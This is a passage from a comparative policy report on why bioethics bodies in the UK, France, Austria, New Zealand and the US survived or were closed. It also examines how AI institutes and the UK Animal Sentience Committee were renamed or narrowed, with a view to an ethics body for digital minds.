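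About a fifth of respondents did not believe that the transfer would save money. Many thought the cost of moving would exceed any savings. The threat of abolition had already led the regulators to make some of the savings the government wanted. By 2012 the HFEA had cut its costs by 25 per cent and the HTA by 27 per cent, and both had reduced their staff and fees, which weakened the financial case for the transfer.

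The bodies that were to take over the work were not ready for it. Almost half of the respondents thought the CQC was unprepared, or feared that fertility and tissue would be neglected among its other responsibilities. The CQC was in serious trouble over failures in regulating hospitals and care homes. Davies and colleagues quote the conclusion of parliament's Public Accounts Committee that it had "failed to fulfil its core role effectively". The Health Research Authority was new, and the Academy of Medical Sciences said it would need considerable time and resources to build the expertise. These doubts came mostly from outsiders, so they are better evidence that the two bodies were unprepared than that they were unwilling.

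The best explanation for the 2013 decision seems to be that the HFEA had no suitable successor. The government could move the HFEA's duties by order, had a majority, and had heard the objections since 2010. But it needed an organisation that could license clinics from the first day, and MPs had just published a damning report on its candidate, the CQC. If the CQC had been a respected regulator with powers across the UK, the HFEA might well have closed in 2015.

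Neither government, however, was hostile to the HFEA's work. Both wanted fewer public bodies, an aim too modest to justify a long fight with doctors and research funders. A government that objected to embryo research itself would have had a stronger motive to abolish the authority and would have worried less about losing its expertise.

### The Human Genetics Commission

The coalition closed the Human Genetics Commission much more easily. A Labour government had set up the commission in 1999 to advise ministers on new developments in human genetics and their ethical and social effects. It had no act of its own and could not license or forbid anything. In 2010 the coalition decided to replace it with a committee of experts inside the health department, and the commission closed in 2012.

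Since the commission had no statute, ministers could end it by administrative decision, without an act or even an order under the Public Bodies Act. The closure was part of a wider reorganisation in which the Department of Health promised "substantial changes" to its 31 advisory bodies by April 2013. The department mentioned this programme in one sentence of its response on the HFEA and the HTA.

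The same government reviewed the HFEA and the commission in the same year, and only the HFEA, which had a statute, survived. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the HFEA's statute from the effect of its licensing powers. No clinic or laboratory needed the commission's permission to work, so ministers did not have to find anyone to take over from it. Even if the commission had been created by an act, the government could have added it to the long list in the Public Bodies Act, and few people outside genetics would have had a practical reason to object.

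The commission had also lasted about twelve years, longer than any of the three US presidential commissions. It worked under two Labour prime ministers and closed two years after the first change of governing party.

Britain could probably do without the commission more easily than some countries, because it also has the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which a charitable foundation set up in 1991. Ministers cannot close the Nuffield Council, but they do not have to respond to it. According to Hansard, it is now reviewing the rule that researchers may not keep human embryos beyond 14 days.

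### An act from 1990

The HFEA is still operating. Its chief executive writes in the *Annual report and accounts* for 2025–26 that it met almost all its performance targets. DHSC published a new framework agreement with the authority in July 2026, which is due for review by May 2029. The agreement offers little extra protection against abolition, since it creates no legal powers and lets ministers choose when to review the authority's status. It also describes how the department would transfer the authority's assets to a successor if the authority closed.

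The authority's more immediate problem is the age of its act, which Parliament has updated by statute only once, in 2008. In a House of Lords debate on fertility law on 4 June 2026, peers from several parties described the resulting problems. The HFEA cannot fine a clinic, so its serious penalties are to suspend or remove a licence, which also harms the clinic's patients. It has no power over online companies that arrange treatment in other people's clinics. When one of these companies, Apricity, closed and left patients in distress, the government could only advise the patients to complain to trading standards officials. The act also does not properly cover eggs and sperm made from skin cells, which scientists may soon be able to produce.

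The HFEA has asked for changes since 2023. It says in *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, that much of the original act still works but that the framework is increasingly out of date.

Lord Winston, a Labour peer and IVF pioneer, called the HFEA "no longer fit for purpose" and questioned why one small area of medicine should have special regulation at all. The British Fertility Society said something similar in 2012. Winston also said that experts abroad laugh at the HFEA, while Deech said that other countries had admired and copied it. Neither is neutral, since Deech used to chair the authority and Winston blames one of its inspections for driving a close colleague out of embryo research.

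Blake replied that the HFEA "remains an important and effective regulator" and accepted that the act needed updating. But she said the government had no time for a bill in the current session of parliament. Deech wanted a select committee and a draft bill, and Blake promised only to consider the options.

Parliamentary time is short, which makes the HFEA hard to abolish but also makes its detailed statute hard to update. A regulator needs precise legal powers, and these go out of date as technology changes. Germany's Ethics Council, by contrast, can start work on a new subject whenever its members choose, because its act is short and gives it no power over anyone. Outdated powers could also weaken the HFEA politically over time, since critics have a better argument for replacing a regulator that cannot deal with new problems.

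### The abolition of NHS England

The government had no time to update the 1990 act, but it was using the same session to abolish NHS England, the much larger statutory body that runs the health service in England. The coalition that tried to close the HFEA had given NHS England its legal basis in an act of 2012. In March 2025 a Labour government announced that it would abolish NHS England and merge its functions into the health department, as DHSC recorded in its assessment of the plan.

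The government introduced the *Health Bill* in the House of Commons on 14 May 2026. The minister Karin Smyth told the committee examining the bill that its first clause "formally abolishes NHS England as a statutory body", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1* (2026). TheyWorkForYou also records her saying five days later that the committee was in "substantial agreement" about abolition. She was describing the response to her own bill, but the Commons did pass it in September with the abolition still included.

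UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026), the official list of the bill's papers, shows that the bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords, where peers consider amendments in detail. The Lords published a seventh list of amendments for that stage on 24 November 2026. The bill still had to pass its report stage and third reading in the Lords, and the two Houses had to agree on any changes, before it could become law. NHS England still existed in law twenty months after the announcement.

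The 1990 act that created the HFEA has the same legal force as the 2012 act that created NHS England, so it gives the HFEA no better protection. A government with a majority in the Commons can repeal either act, because the British constitution has no higher law to prevent it and the House of Lords can delay most bills but cannot usually block them. The same is true of the 2022 act that created the UK's Animal Sentience Committee, an advisory body.

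The abolition of NHS England differs from the proposed closure of the HFEA in what the government stood to gain and in who would take over the work. Ministers say that abolishing NHS England will end duplication between two national headquarters. Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), a law firm's article, reports that the changes should contribute to savings of up to £1 billion a year. The health department will take over the work itself, so it does not have to persuade another organisation to accept it. According to The King's Fund's *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)*, the bill also increases the health secretary's powers over the service. Closing the HFEA would have saved far less. It would also have given ministers few powers they wanted, since most politicians are glad to leave decisions about individual embryo research projects to someone else.

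The bill would also abolish Healthwatch, which represents patients, and merge the body that investigates safety failures in the health service into the CQC. The merger resembles the 2012 plan for the CQC to take over the HFEA's work. The 2011 powers to move the HFEA's functions by order expired after five years, so the government would now need a new act to close it. A few clauses in a bill like this would be enough, as long as they also named someone to issue the licences and keep the register.

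## France, Austria and New Zealand: councils founded without a statute

France, Austria and New Zealand each founded a national bioethics council by executive decision. The French committee dates from 1983 and the Austrian commission from 2001, and both still exist. New Zealand appointed the members of its Bioethics Council in December 2002, and a new government closed the council in March 2009. Only the French council later gained a statute, so the Austrian commission is stronger evidence that a council can last without one.

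### France: from decree to statute

President François Mitterrand created the National Consultative Ethics Committee (CCNE, from its French initials) by a decree of 23 February 1983. Parliament wrote it into a law of 29 July 1994. CCNE (2022) lists later laws and decrees on its powers, members and procedures. The 1983 decree is no longer in force, according to AP-HP's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2002), a legal guide from the Paris public hospitals. The public health code now sets out the committee's task.

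Fuchs praised the committee for its continuity through several changes of government and president, though every change of president came after the statute. Mitterrand stayed in office until May 1995, ten months after parliament passed the law. Jacques Chirac, Nicolas Sarkozy, François Hollande and Emmanuel Macron each inherited a committee that only parliament could abolish.

The committee went through three changes of governing party while it still rested on a decree. The right won control of the government in 1986, lost it in 1988 and won it again in 1993. But Mitterrand, who had founded the committee, was president throughout, and a prime minister who wanted to close it would probably have had to fight him over a body that could only give advice.

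A parliament with a right-wing majority then gave this Socialist president's committee its statute. Didier Sicard, who chaired the committee from 1999 to 2007, suggests in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pionnière, la France reste fidèle à ses principes* that it probably earned the statute through the quality of its work, and adds that the bioethics laws largely adopted its opinions. Sicard is not a neutral judge, but the committee had at least had eleven years to show politicians on both sides what it was for.

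The French rules also make it difficult for a president to capture the committee through appointments. Under the current article of the code, as reproduced by the legal website French Business Law, the president of the Republic directly chooses only six of the 46 members, the chair and five people from the country's main philosophical and spiritual traditions. Fuchs listed those traditions in 2005 as Catholicism, Protestantism, Judaism, Islam and Marxism. Other seats go to a member of each parliamentary chamber, a member of each of the two highest courts and people proposed by ministers. In 2005 research bodies and universities filled another fifteen.

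The prime minister's budget funds the committee, but the committee's chair authorises the spending under a 2005 decree that appears in AP-HP's *Comité consultatif national d'éthique pour les sciences de la vie*.

### The French duty to consult

Since 2011 the law has required the committee to organise États généraux, a national public consultation, before any change to the bioethics laws. CCNE (2023) describes regular revision of these laws, every five to seven years, as unique to France. If a government closed the committee or left its seats empty and then proposed new rules on embryo research, opponents could say that the bill had skipped a step the law requires. Parliament could delete that step in the same bill, so the protection is more political than legal, but ministers would still have to explain why they did not want the public consulted.

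The committee ran a consultation of this kind in 2018, and the latest revision became law in 2021. That law also requires the committee to hold annual public debates with regional ethics centres, so it now has legal duties even in years when no revision is under way.

The timetable is looser than the committee's description suggests. Parliament passed bioethics laws in 1994, 2004, 2011 and 2021, at intervals of ten, seven and ten years. Before the 2004 law, the prime minister asked the committee for its views on a draft in November 2000 and received them in January 2001. The committee reported that it was divided over therapeutic cloning (cloning embryos to obtain cells for treatment). Fuchs recounts that the government then postponed the revision several times. On a cycle of five to seven years, the next revision would fall between 2026 and 2028, but a government that finds the subject awkward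 can wait. The duty to consult does not require it to involve the committee until it acts.

The duty began in 2011, when the committee was already 28 years old, so it also cannot explain the committee's early survival. Mitterrand's decree had required only an annual public conference.

The committee's legal status changed even after it was set by statute. The 2004 law made it an "independent authority", a change the government had supported in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale. In 2016 the Senate passed a bill that removed this status. Le Déaut and Le Dain (2016), in *Amendement no CL1*, proposed to keep it but withdrew their amendment. Eight months later, Le Déaut, Claeys and Le Dain (2016) tried again in *Amendement no CL47*, arguing that the public would see the loss of status as a demotion, but they did not move the amendment. The code now calls the committee an "independent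 institution". The committee has since run a national consultation and gained new duties, so the change of label seems to have done little harm.

### Austria: 25 years on a chancellor's order

Chancellor Wolfgang Schüssel of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) set up Austria's Bioethics Commission at the Federal Chancellery by order on 29 June 2001. It advises the chancellor on ethical questions arising from advances in human medicine and biology. The Chancellery's official web page, *Bioethics Commission*, still gives Schüssel's order as the legal basis. Chancellors amended the order in 2003, 2005 and 2012, but parliament has never replaced it with an act, so a chancellor could end the commission by issuing another order.

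The chancellor also appoints the members for limited, renewable terms. In a parliamentary answer, Schüssel (2001) said the criterion for membership was expertise in fields such as medicine, genetics, law, philosophy and theology. When a member of parliament asked in 2022 who had served on the commission since it began, the reply referred to the commission's annual reports to the chancellor (Austrian Parliament, 2022).

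The commission's closeness to one politician attracted suspicion. In the summer of 2001 a campaign against the European convention on biomedicine founded a rival ethics commission. According to Ratzer, it wanted to offer the government a second opinion and give people with disabilities a hearing. In 2011 a contributor to the doctors' journal Österreichische Ärztezeitung complained that the original commission's founding order used the word "ethics" only in the commission's name. The sociologist Bogner also noted, in *Ethisierung und die Marginalisierung der Ethik*, that the order did not list ethics among the disciplines that members should represent. The politicians with the power to close the commission kept it despite these criticisms.

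| In office from | Governing parties | Chancellors |
|---|---|---|
| February 2000 | ÖVP with the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ), later with its breakaway, the BZÖ | Schüssel |
| January 2007 | Social Democrats (SPÖ), ÖVP | Gusenbauer, Faymann, Kern |
| December 2017 | ÖVP, FPÖ | Kurz |
| June 2019 | Caretaker cabinet without parties | Bierlein |
| January 2020 | ÖVP, Greens | Kurz, Schallenberg, Nehammer |
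| March 2025 | ÖVP, SPÖ, liberals (NEOS) | Stocker |

The commission's most serious test came in 2007, when the Social Democrat Alfred Gusenbauer became chancellor and inherited advisers chosen by the conservative Wolfgang Schüssel. He could have closed the commission, as Obama later closed Bush's council, but he kept it. In 2012 his successor Werner Faymann, also a Social Democrat, amended Schüssel's order instead of writing his own.

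This is strong evidence that an executive-created council can outlast the government that founded it. It is weaker evidence that such a council is safe from its founders' opponents, because the People's Party has belonged to every elected government since 2001. It was out of power only during the seven-month caretaker cabinet of 2019, which had no programme of its own. A Social Democratic chancellor who wanted to scrap the commission would have had to do it while in coalition with Schüssel's party. Germany's first council had similar protection in 2005.

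The order has one practical advantage over a statute. Chancellors changed it three times in eleven years without a bill.

### New Zealand: closed within four months of a new government

New Zealand's council, Toi te Taiao, grew out of a public argument about genetically modified organisms. A royal commission recommended it, and according to Cole's *Toi Te Taiao* (2003), the cabinet approved its terms of reference in May 2002. Marian Hobbs, the Labour environment minister, announced the members on 10 December that year. In the New Zealand Government's *Bioethics Council appointed* (2002), she called the council "an essential plank" in regulating genetic modification and said the government had promised to establish it before a moratorium ended in October 2003. The Green Party, which was to Labour's left, questioned in *Bioethics Council likely to be talkfest* whether the council would offer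 more than interesting philosophical debate.

The council was a ministerial advisory committee. Cole reported that the government would review it after two years, when it might become a statutory body. Labour stayed in power until late 2008 but never passed an act to make it one.

The council spent much of its effort on public discussion. It held nationwide dialogues on putting human genes into other organisms and on transplanting animal organs into people, and then a deliberation on prenatal testing. Sartor and Wright (2020), in *Toi te Taiao*, report that thousands of people took part, but that the government never formally responded to any of the council's recommendations. The council said that ministers had followed much of its advice. They could have done so without responding formally, but the lack of formal replies left the council with little official proof of its usefulness when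 it needed some.

The National Party won the November 2008 election. On 6 March 2009 the New Zealand Labour Party's *Maori Party must speak to save Bioethics Council* (2009) warned that the cabinet was about to close the council. Nanaia Mahuta, Labour's environment spokesperson, urged the Māori Party, on whose votes National partly relied, to speak up for the council because it had given Māori a way to be heard on genetic modification. The cabinet closed the council that month, as the New Zealand Ministry for the Environment's *Report of the Ministry for the Environment* for 2008–09 records. The cabinet needed no bill to do so and held no public consultation.

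Nick Smith, the new environment minister, announced the closure on 11 March along with four other cuts. His statement survives on the website of a Brazilian environmental group, Pick-upau (2009). He said the council was closing because Labour had left a NZ$26 million gap in the ministry's budget and because other committees "somewhat duplicated" the council's work. Soon afterwards, the American bioethicist Johnson reported that the government had called the work "redundant and unnecessary", which is stronger than Smith's wording in that statement.

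The savings were small. The council spent about NZ$1.3 million in its last full financial year, roughly a twentieth of the gap. Closing it early also let the ministry cut the council's budget for the year in progress from NZ$1.34 million to NZ$0.92 million.

The claim of duplication is harder to judge. Smith named the health ministry's national ethics committee, the advisory committee on assisted reproduction, the Environmental Risk Management Authority and the authority's Māori advisory committee. There was some overlap, since both the council and the assisted reproduction committee consulted the public about reproductive technology, but for different purposes. *Bioethics and Politics*, an editorial from the Nathaniel Centre, a Catholic bioethics centre, notes that the committee asked for comments on specific proposals under an existing act, whereas the council started with open questions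 about people's values. In *Bioethics Council Rejects Govt Duplication Claim* (Toi te Taiao: the Bioethics Council, 2009), the council's members cited an independent review that found no other government body with the same breadth and focus on public deliberation.

No single body took over that work. The Interchurch Bioethics Council's *John Key called on to retain Bioethics Council* warned the prime minister that no remaining committee considered euthanasia, animal-to-human transplants or foods matched to a person's genes. Smith replied, in effect, that the existing committees would cover what mattered.

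Those committees had a firmer legal basis. The National Ethics Advisory Committee worked under a health act of 2000. Parliament replaced that act in 2022 but kept the committee, according to the *NEAC Annual Report 2022*. The New Zealand Ministry of Health was advertising for new members in February 2026. Once the cabinet had decided there were too many committees, the one without an act was the easiest to close. The others also had practical jobs, such as setting ethical standards for health research, which someone else would have had to take over if they closed.

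### What differed

| | France | Austria | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own statute | Since 1994 | None | None, though Labour had considered it |
| Recurring task | Consultation before each revision of the law; annual debates | Annual report to the chancellor | Chose its own projects |
| Place in government | Funded from the prime minister's budget | Federal Chancellery | Environment ministry |
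| Founder's party first wholly out of power | 1995, ten months after the statute | 2019, for seven months | 2008, and the council closed within four months |

Association with one party probably did the most damage in New Zealand. The council was six years old and had worked only under Labour governments. When Smith announced its closure, he attacked his predecessors' programmes as "expensive slogans", and the council's main defender in parliament was the party he had just beaten. The French committee had worked under governments of both left and right, and had gained a statute, by the time its founder's party lost all its power. In Austria the founder's party has rarely been out of government.

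Conversion to statute may well have helped the French committee after 1995, but it cannot explain how the committee survived its first eleven years or how the Austrian commission has survived. The recurring task explains even less, because Austria's commission has lasted with little more than a yearly report to write. New Zealand's council had nothing comparable to the French consultation. Its original link to the moratorium on genetic modification stopped mattering in 2003, and after that no law or official procedure depended on its next report.

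The New Zealand council was also at a disadvantage because of its host ministry. The Austrian commission advises the chancellor, who can close it but may also want its help with a difficult bill. The New Zealand council dealt with medicine, reproduction and Māori values from inside an environment ministry, where it competed for money with work on climate change and fresh water. Smith could close it and spend the savings on his own priorities. In *Government delivers on environmental priorities*, the New Zealand Government's statement on the May 2009 budget, he listed the March cuts among the sources of money for his new programmes.

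## Public bodies for AI and for animal sentience

Four public bodies come closest to an ethics body for digital minds. Three deal with AI: the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute. Governments created all three without legislation. The fourth, the UK's Animal Sentience Committee, was created by statute and examines how government policy affects animals that can feel. Each has been through one change of governing party, in July 2024 in the UK and in January 2025 in the US.

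### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Theresa May's Conservative government launched the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in June 2018. Its independent advisory board was meant to "anticipate gaps in the governance landscape" for AI and other data-driven technology, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. The centre's early reviews covered online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions.

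Ministers said in 2018 that they intended to establish the centre in statute eventually, but Parliament never passed an act for it. The centre stayed inside a government department, so ministers could reshape it by announcement. They did so in September 2021, changing both its role and the make-up of its board (UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). Two years later the centre described its job as helping organisations to innovate by developing tools that gave them confidence in AI (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation*, 2023), which is quite different from looking for gaps in the rules.

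The advisory board met for the last time on 5 September 2023, under an interim chair, and closed four days later, according to minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023). The government made no public announcement. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the board, the minister Viscount Camrose replied that its members' fixed terms had ended and that the centre would now use "a broader pool of expertise" from across the department (Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023).

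The timing was awkward because Rishi Sunak was about to host an international summit on AI safety. The Record pointed out that the board had worked on practical questions about Britain's existing uses of AI. Sunak's critics thought he preferred to focus on more dramatic risks.

In February 2024 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The government said the new name highlighted the unit's work on tools for adopting AI responsibly, which supported a departmental mission that included economic growth (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit). In October 2025 a Labour minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that the new name had not altered the remit, although the centre's functions had evolved since 2018 (Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). He was probably right about the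 remit, since the centre had moved away from independent advice well before the name changed.

Labour then broke up the unit. In January 2025, six months after the election, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that other teams in the technology department would absorb the unit's work. It cited the department's expanded Government Digital Service and new AI Opportunities Unit as the reason. Parallel Parliament records that the work on algorithmic transparency and responsible use of AI in the public sector went to the Government Digital Service, where it joined an existing data ethics team.

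Even this arrangement lasted only eighteen months. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the technology department and moved the Government Digital Service to the culture department, where the centre had started. The staff who work on algorithmic transparency have presumably moved with it, so some of the centre's expertise survives. But no independent board directs their work or publishes advice that ministers might dislike.

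### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. The institute was supposed to lead American work on AI safety and trust, partly by testing advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

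On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. His plan, set out in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, kept much of the institute's mandate. The centre would stay in NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for national security risks.

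The purpose of the testing changed. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rival countries' AI systems and oppose what it considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Understand AI risks and advise on reducing them | Help industry develop and secure commercial AI |
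| Testing of models | For safety and trust | For demonstrable national security risks, and to compare US systems with rivals' |
| Work abroad | Cooperation on AI safety | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and promote US standards |
| Place in government | NIST | NIST |
| Founding act | None | None |

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The testing continued, which supports MacKenzie, but Carvao has the better case on its purpose. Work on digital minds would also be hard to fit under the new wording, because nobody can yet demonstrate whether an AI system can suffer.

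In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to his former employer, the AI company Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models.

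In late September Donald Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI then got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

By November the centre's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A White House official had earlier said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the centre's leadership closer to the president's staff (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president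 could bring the centre more attention and money, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

Transformer describes the centre as sidelined rather than threatened, because it played only a small part when the administration restricted Anthropic's most powerful models in 2026. The centre still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but no official or company had a legal duty to listen to them.

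### Bills to give the US centre a statute

Congress has funded the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) without passing an act to establish it. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Both parties say they want to make the centre permanent. In February 2026 two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill to write it into law, after a version of the bill had cleared a Senate committee in 2024 (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). In June the House science committee unanimously approved a separate bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation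 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte thought this was too little money and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

Obernolte argued that it was unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also supported a statute, though he wanted the centre to focus on technical standards. But Obernolte's bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, when he still hoped for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

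Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that it is unclear what AI legislation they will pursue. In late 2026 the centre therefore still rested on an executive decision.

Transformer argues that a statute would protect the centre from political influence and from abolition by a hostile administration. A statute would help guard against abolition, but the administration has shown no wish to abolish the centre, and it supported a statute in the same year that it stopped the centre from publishing. To protect the centre's independence, an act would also need to specify who may remove the director and when the centre must publish its results.

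### The UK AI Security Institute

Sunak's government launched the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023, also without a statute. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been one of the main subjects of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which Labour had broken up the month before.

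Kyle had also said in late 2024 that he wanted to make the institute an arm's-length body by law. The institute had no act of its own when Burnham moved it and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The government wanted AI policy near the prime minister because it considered the use of AI across the civil service urgent, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, as reported in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

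The institute has so far done well despite its weak legal position. Transformer put its funding at almost six times that of its American counterpart and its staff at more than three times as large. OpenAI and Anthropic both list weaknesses that the institute found in their models, but none found by the American centre. The institute has no regulatory powers, but it works closely with the UK's cybersecurity agency. One of its leaders, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until September 2026, when she became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

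When Labour took office, the institute and the former Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had the same legal form and belonged to the same department. Within eight months ministers had dissolved the centre and given the institute a new name and a narrower remit, so legal form cannot explain why only the institute survived. The institute could test advanced models, which few other public bodies could do, and its results were useful for national security. The centre's remaining work overlapped with that of other teams in the department.

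### The Animal Sentience Committee

The European Union's treaties require governments to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings when they make certain policies. This duty stopped applying to the UK after it left the EU. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 replaced it with a different arrangement.

The Act requires the secretary of state to "establish and maintain" an Animal Sentience Committee. Because of the word "maintain", a minister who let the committee lapse would be breaking the law, and an animal welfare group could ask a court to intervene. But somebody has to be willing to enforce such a duty, and nobody was when the US health department left its Ethics Advisory Board unfilled.

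The committee may report on any policy that the UK government is developing or carrying out, or has already carried out, without waiting for a minister to ask. Each report considers whether the government has paid "all due regard" to the ways in which the policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The reports therefore examine how ministers reached a decision. The committee can find that they overlooked the suffering of farmed fish, for example, but it cannot change the policy.

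When the committee publishes a report, the secretary of state must lay a response before Parliament within three months. None of the three AI bodies has ever had a right to such a response, and neither did New Zealand's Bioethics Council. The British duty is modest because the Act does not require the minister to accept anything and sets no standard for the minister's reasons. A minister could reject every recommendation in a few paragraphs. The main benefit is that the refusal would be public, and members of parliament could question the minister about it.

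The Act does not guarantee the committee a budget. The secretary of state appoints its members, so it could also be captured through appointments. Government departments have no duty to consult the committee before deciding on a policy, which makes it easier to ignore than the French ethics committee.

### Why the committee cannot consider AI systems

The committee's subject is animals, which the Act defines as vertebrates other than humans, cephalopod molluscs (such as octopuses and squid) and decapod crustaceans (such as crabs and lobsters). This definition excludes AI systems. Ministers can extend it by regulations, but only to other invertebrates. They could add insects if the evidence for insect sentience grew stronger, but Parliament would have to amend the Act to add AI systems.

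The committee could report on the government's AI policy if the policy affected animals, for instance by encouraging farmers to manage livestock with automated systems, but it could not consider whether the systems themselves had interests.

The government widened the definition once, while the bill was in Parliament. The original bill covered only vertebrates, but the government added cephalopods and decapods after a review it had commissioned, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, found strong evidence that they were sentient. This precedent is encouraging for any group whose sentience is in doubt, because ministers acted on evidence that fell short of proof. But scientists can compare the nervous systems and behaviour of octopuses and crabs with those of other animals. Comparable evidence would be harder to gather for a computer program, especially one trained on human descriptions of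 feelings.

### Names, mandates and legal duties

| Body | Formal survival in late 2026 | Change of mandate | Legal duties owed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Ended in January 2025; other teams absorbed its work | From advice on governing AI to helping organisations adopt it | None |
| US AI Safety Institute | Continues under its third name | From AI risks in general to national security, standards and competitiveness | None |
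| UK AI Safety Institute | Continues as the AI Security Institute, now in the Cabinet Office | Security risks kept; bias and free speech excluded | None |
| Animal Sentience Committee | Required by the 2022 Act, which has no closing date | Set by the Act | The secretary of state must maintain it and answer its reports within three months |

Renaming a body is politically much easier than closing it. Staff keep their jobs, companies keep their contacts, and ministers can truthfully say that the work continues. After the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, it still had a head of AI safety, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. But all three AI bodies narrowed their work when they were renamed, and the questions they gave up were mostly ethical, such as whether an algorithm treats people fairly.

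A reasonable defence of these changes is that a small institute that tries to cover biological weapons, biased algorithms and free speech may cover none of them well, and the UK institute's results suggest that concentrating on security has worked. But someone else then has to take on the other questions, and neither government created an independent body to do so.

An ethics body for digital minds would be especially exposed to this kind of change. Its staff would need to understand how AI systems work, and a government that had lost interest in the systems' welfare could easily give people with those skills other work. Writing the body's remit into an act would make this harder. Even Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" applied only to non-statutory documents and left the definition of artificial intelligence in federal law unchanged.

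## Whether the statute explains the survival

Among fourteen bioethics bodies in six countries, whether a body had a closing date predicts its survival better than whether the legislature created it, though fourteen cases cannot settle the question. Their records give little support to the common view that bodies created by statute last and those created by executive decision do not. Larger studies of government agencies suggest that a statute does help an agency survive, but the American researchers who tested this left out advisory bodies.

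### Fourteen bodies compared

In this table, the bodies founded by statute come first. Every change of coalition in Germany and Austria counts as a change of governing parties. The table leaves out the AI institutes and the Animal Sentience Committee, which are newer and do different work.

| Body | Founding instrument | Closing date | Role | Who appoints | Changes of governing parties survived | Attacks | Outcome |
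|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission, US (1974) | Statute | Yes | Adviser | Health secretary | 1 | None known | Finished its task, 1978 |
| President's Commission, US (1978) | Statute | Yes | Adviser | President | 1 | None known | Expired, 1983 |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, US (1985) | Statute | Yes | Adviser | Twelve members of Congress | 0 | Deadlock over abortion | Expired, 1989 |
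| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), UK (1990) | Statute | No | Regulator | Health secretary | 3 | Two plans to abolish it | Still working |
| German Ethics Council (2007) | Statute | No | Adviser | President of the Bundestag, on proposals from parliament and government | 5 | None known | Still working |
| National Consultative Ethics Committee, France (1983) | Decree, then statute in 1994 | No | Adviser | President, ministers, parliament, courts, research bodies | 3 before the statute, several since | Lost its "independent authority" label | Still working |
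| Ethics Advisory Board, US (1975) | Departmental regulations | Yes | Adviser whose opinion some research needed | Health secretary | 0 | Accused of duplication | Disbanded, 1980 |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, US (1995) | Executive order | Yes | Adviser | President | 1 | None known | Lapsed, 2001 |
| President's Council on Bioethics, US (2001) | Executive order | Yes | Adviser | President | 0 | New president called it too philosophical | Dismissed, 2009 |
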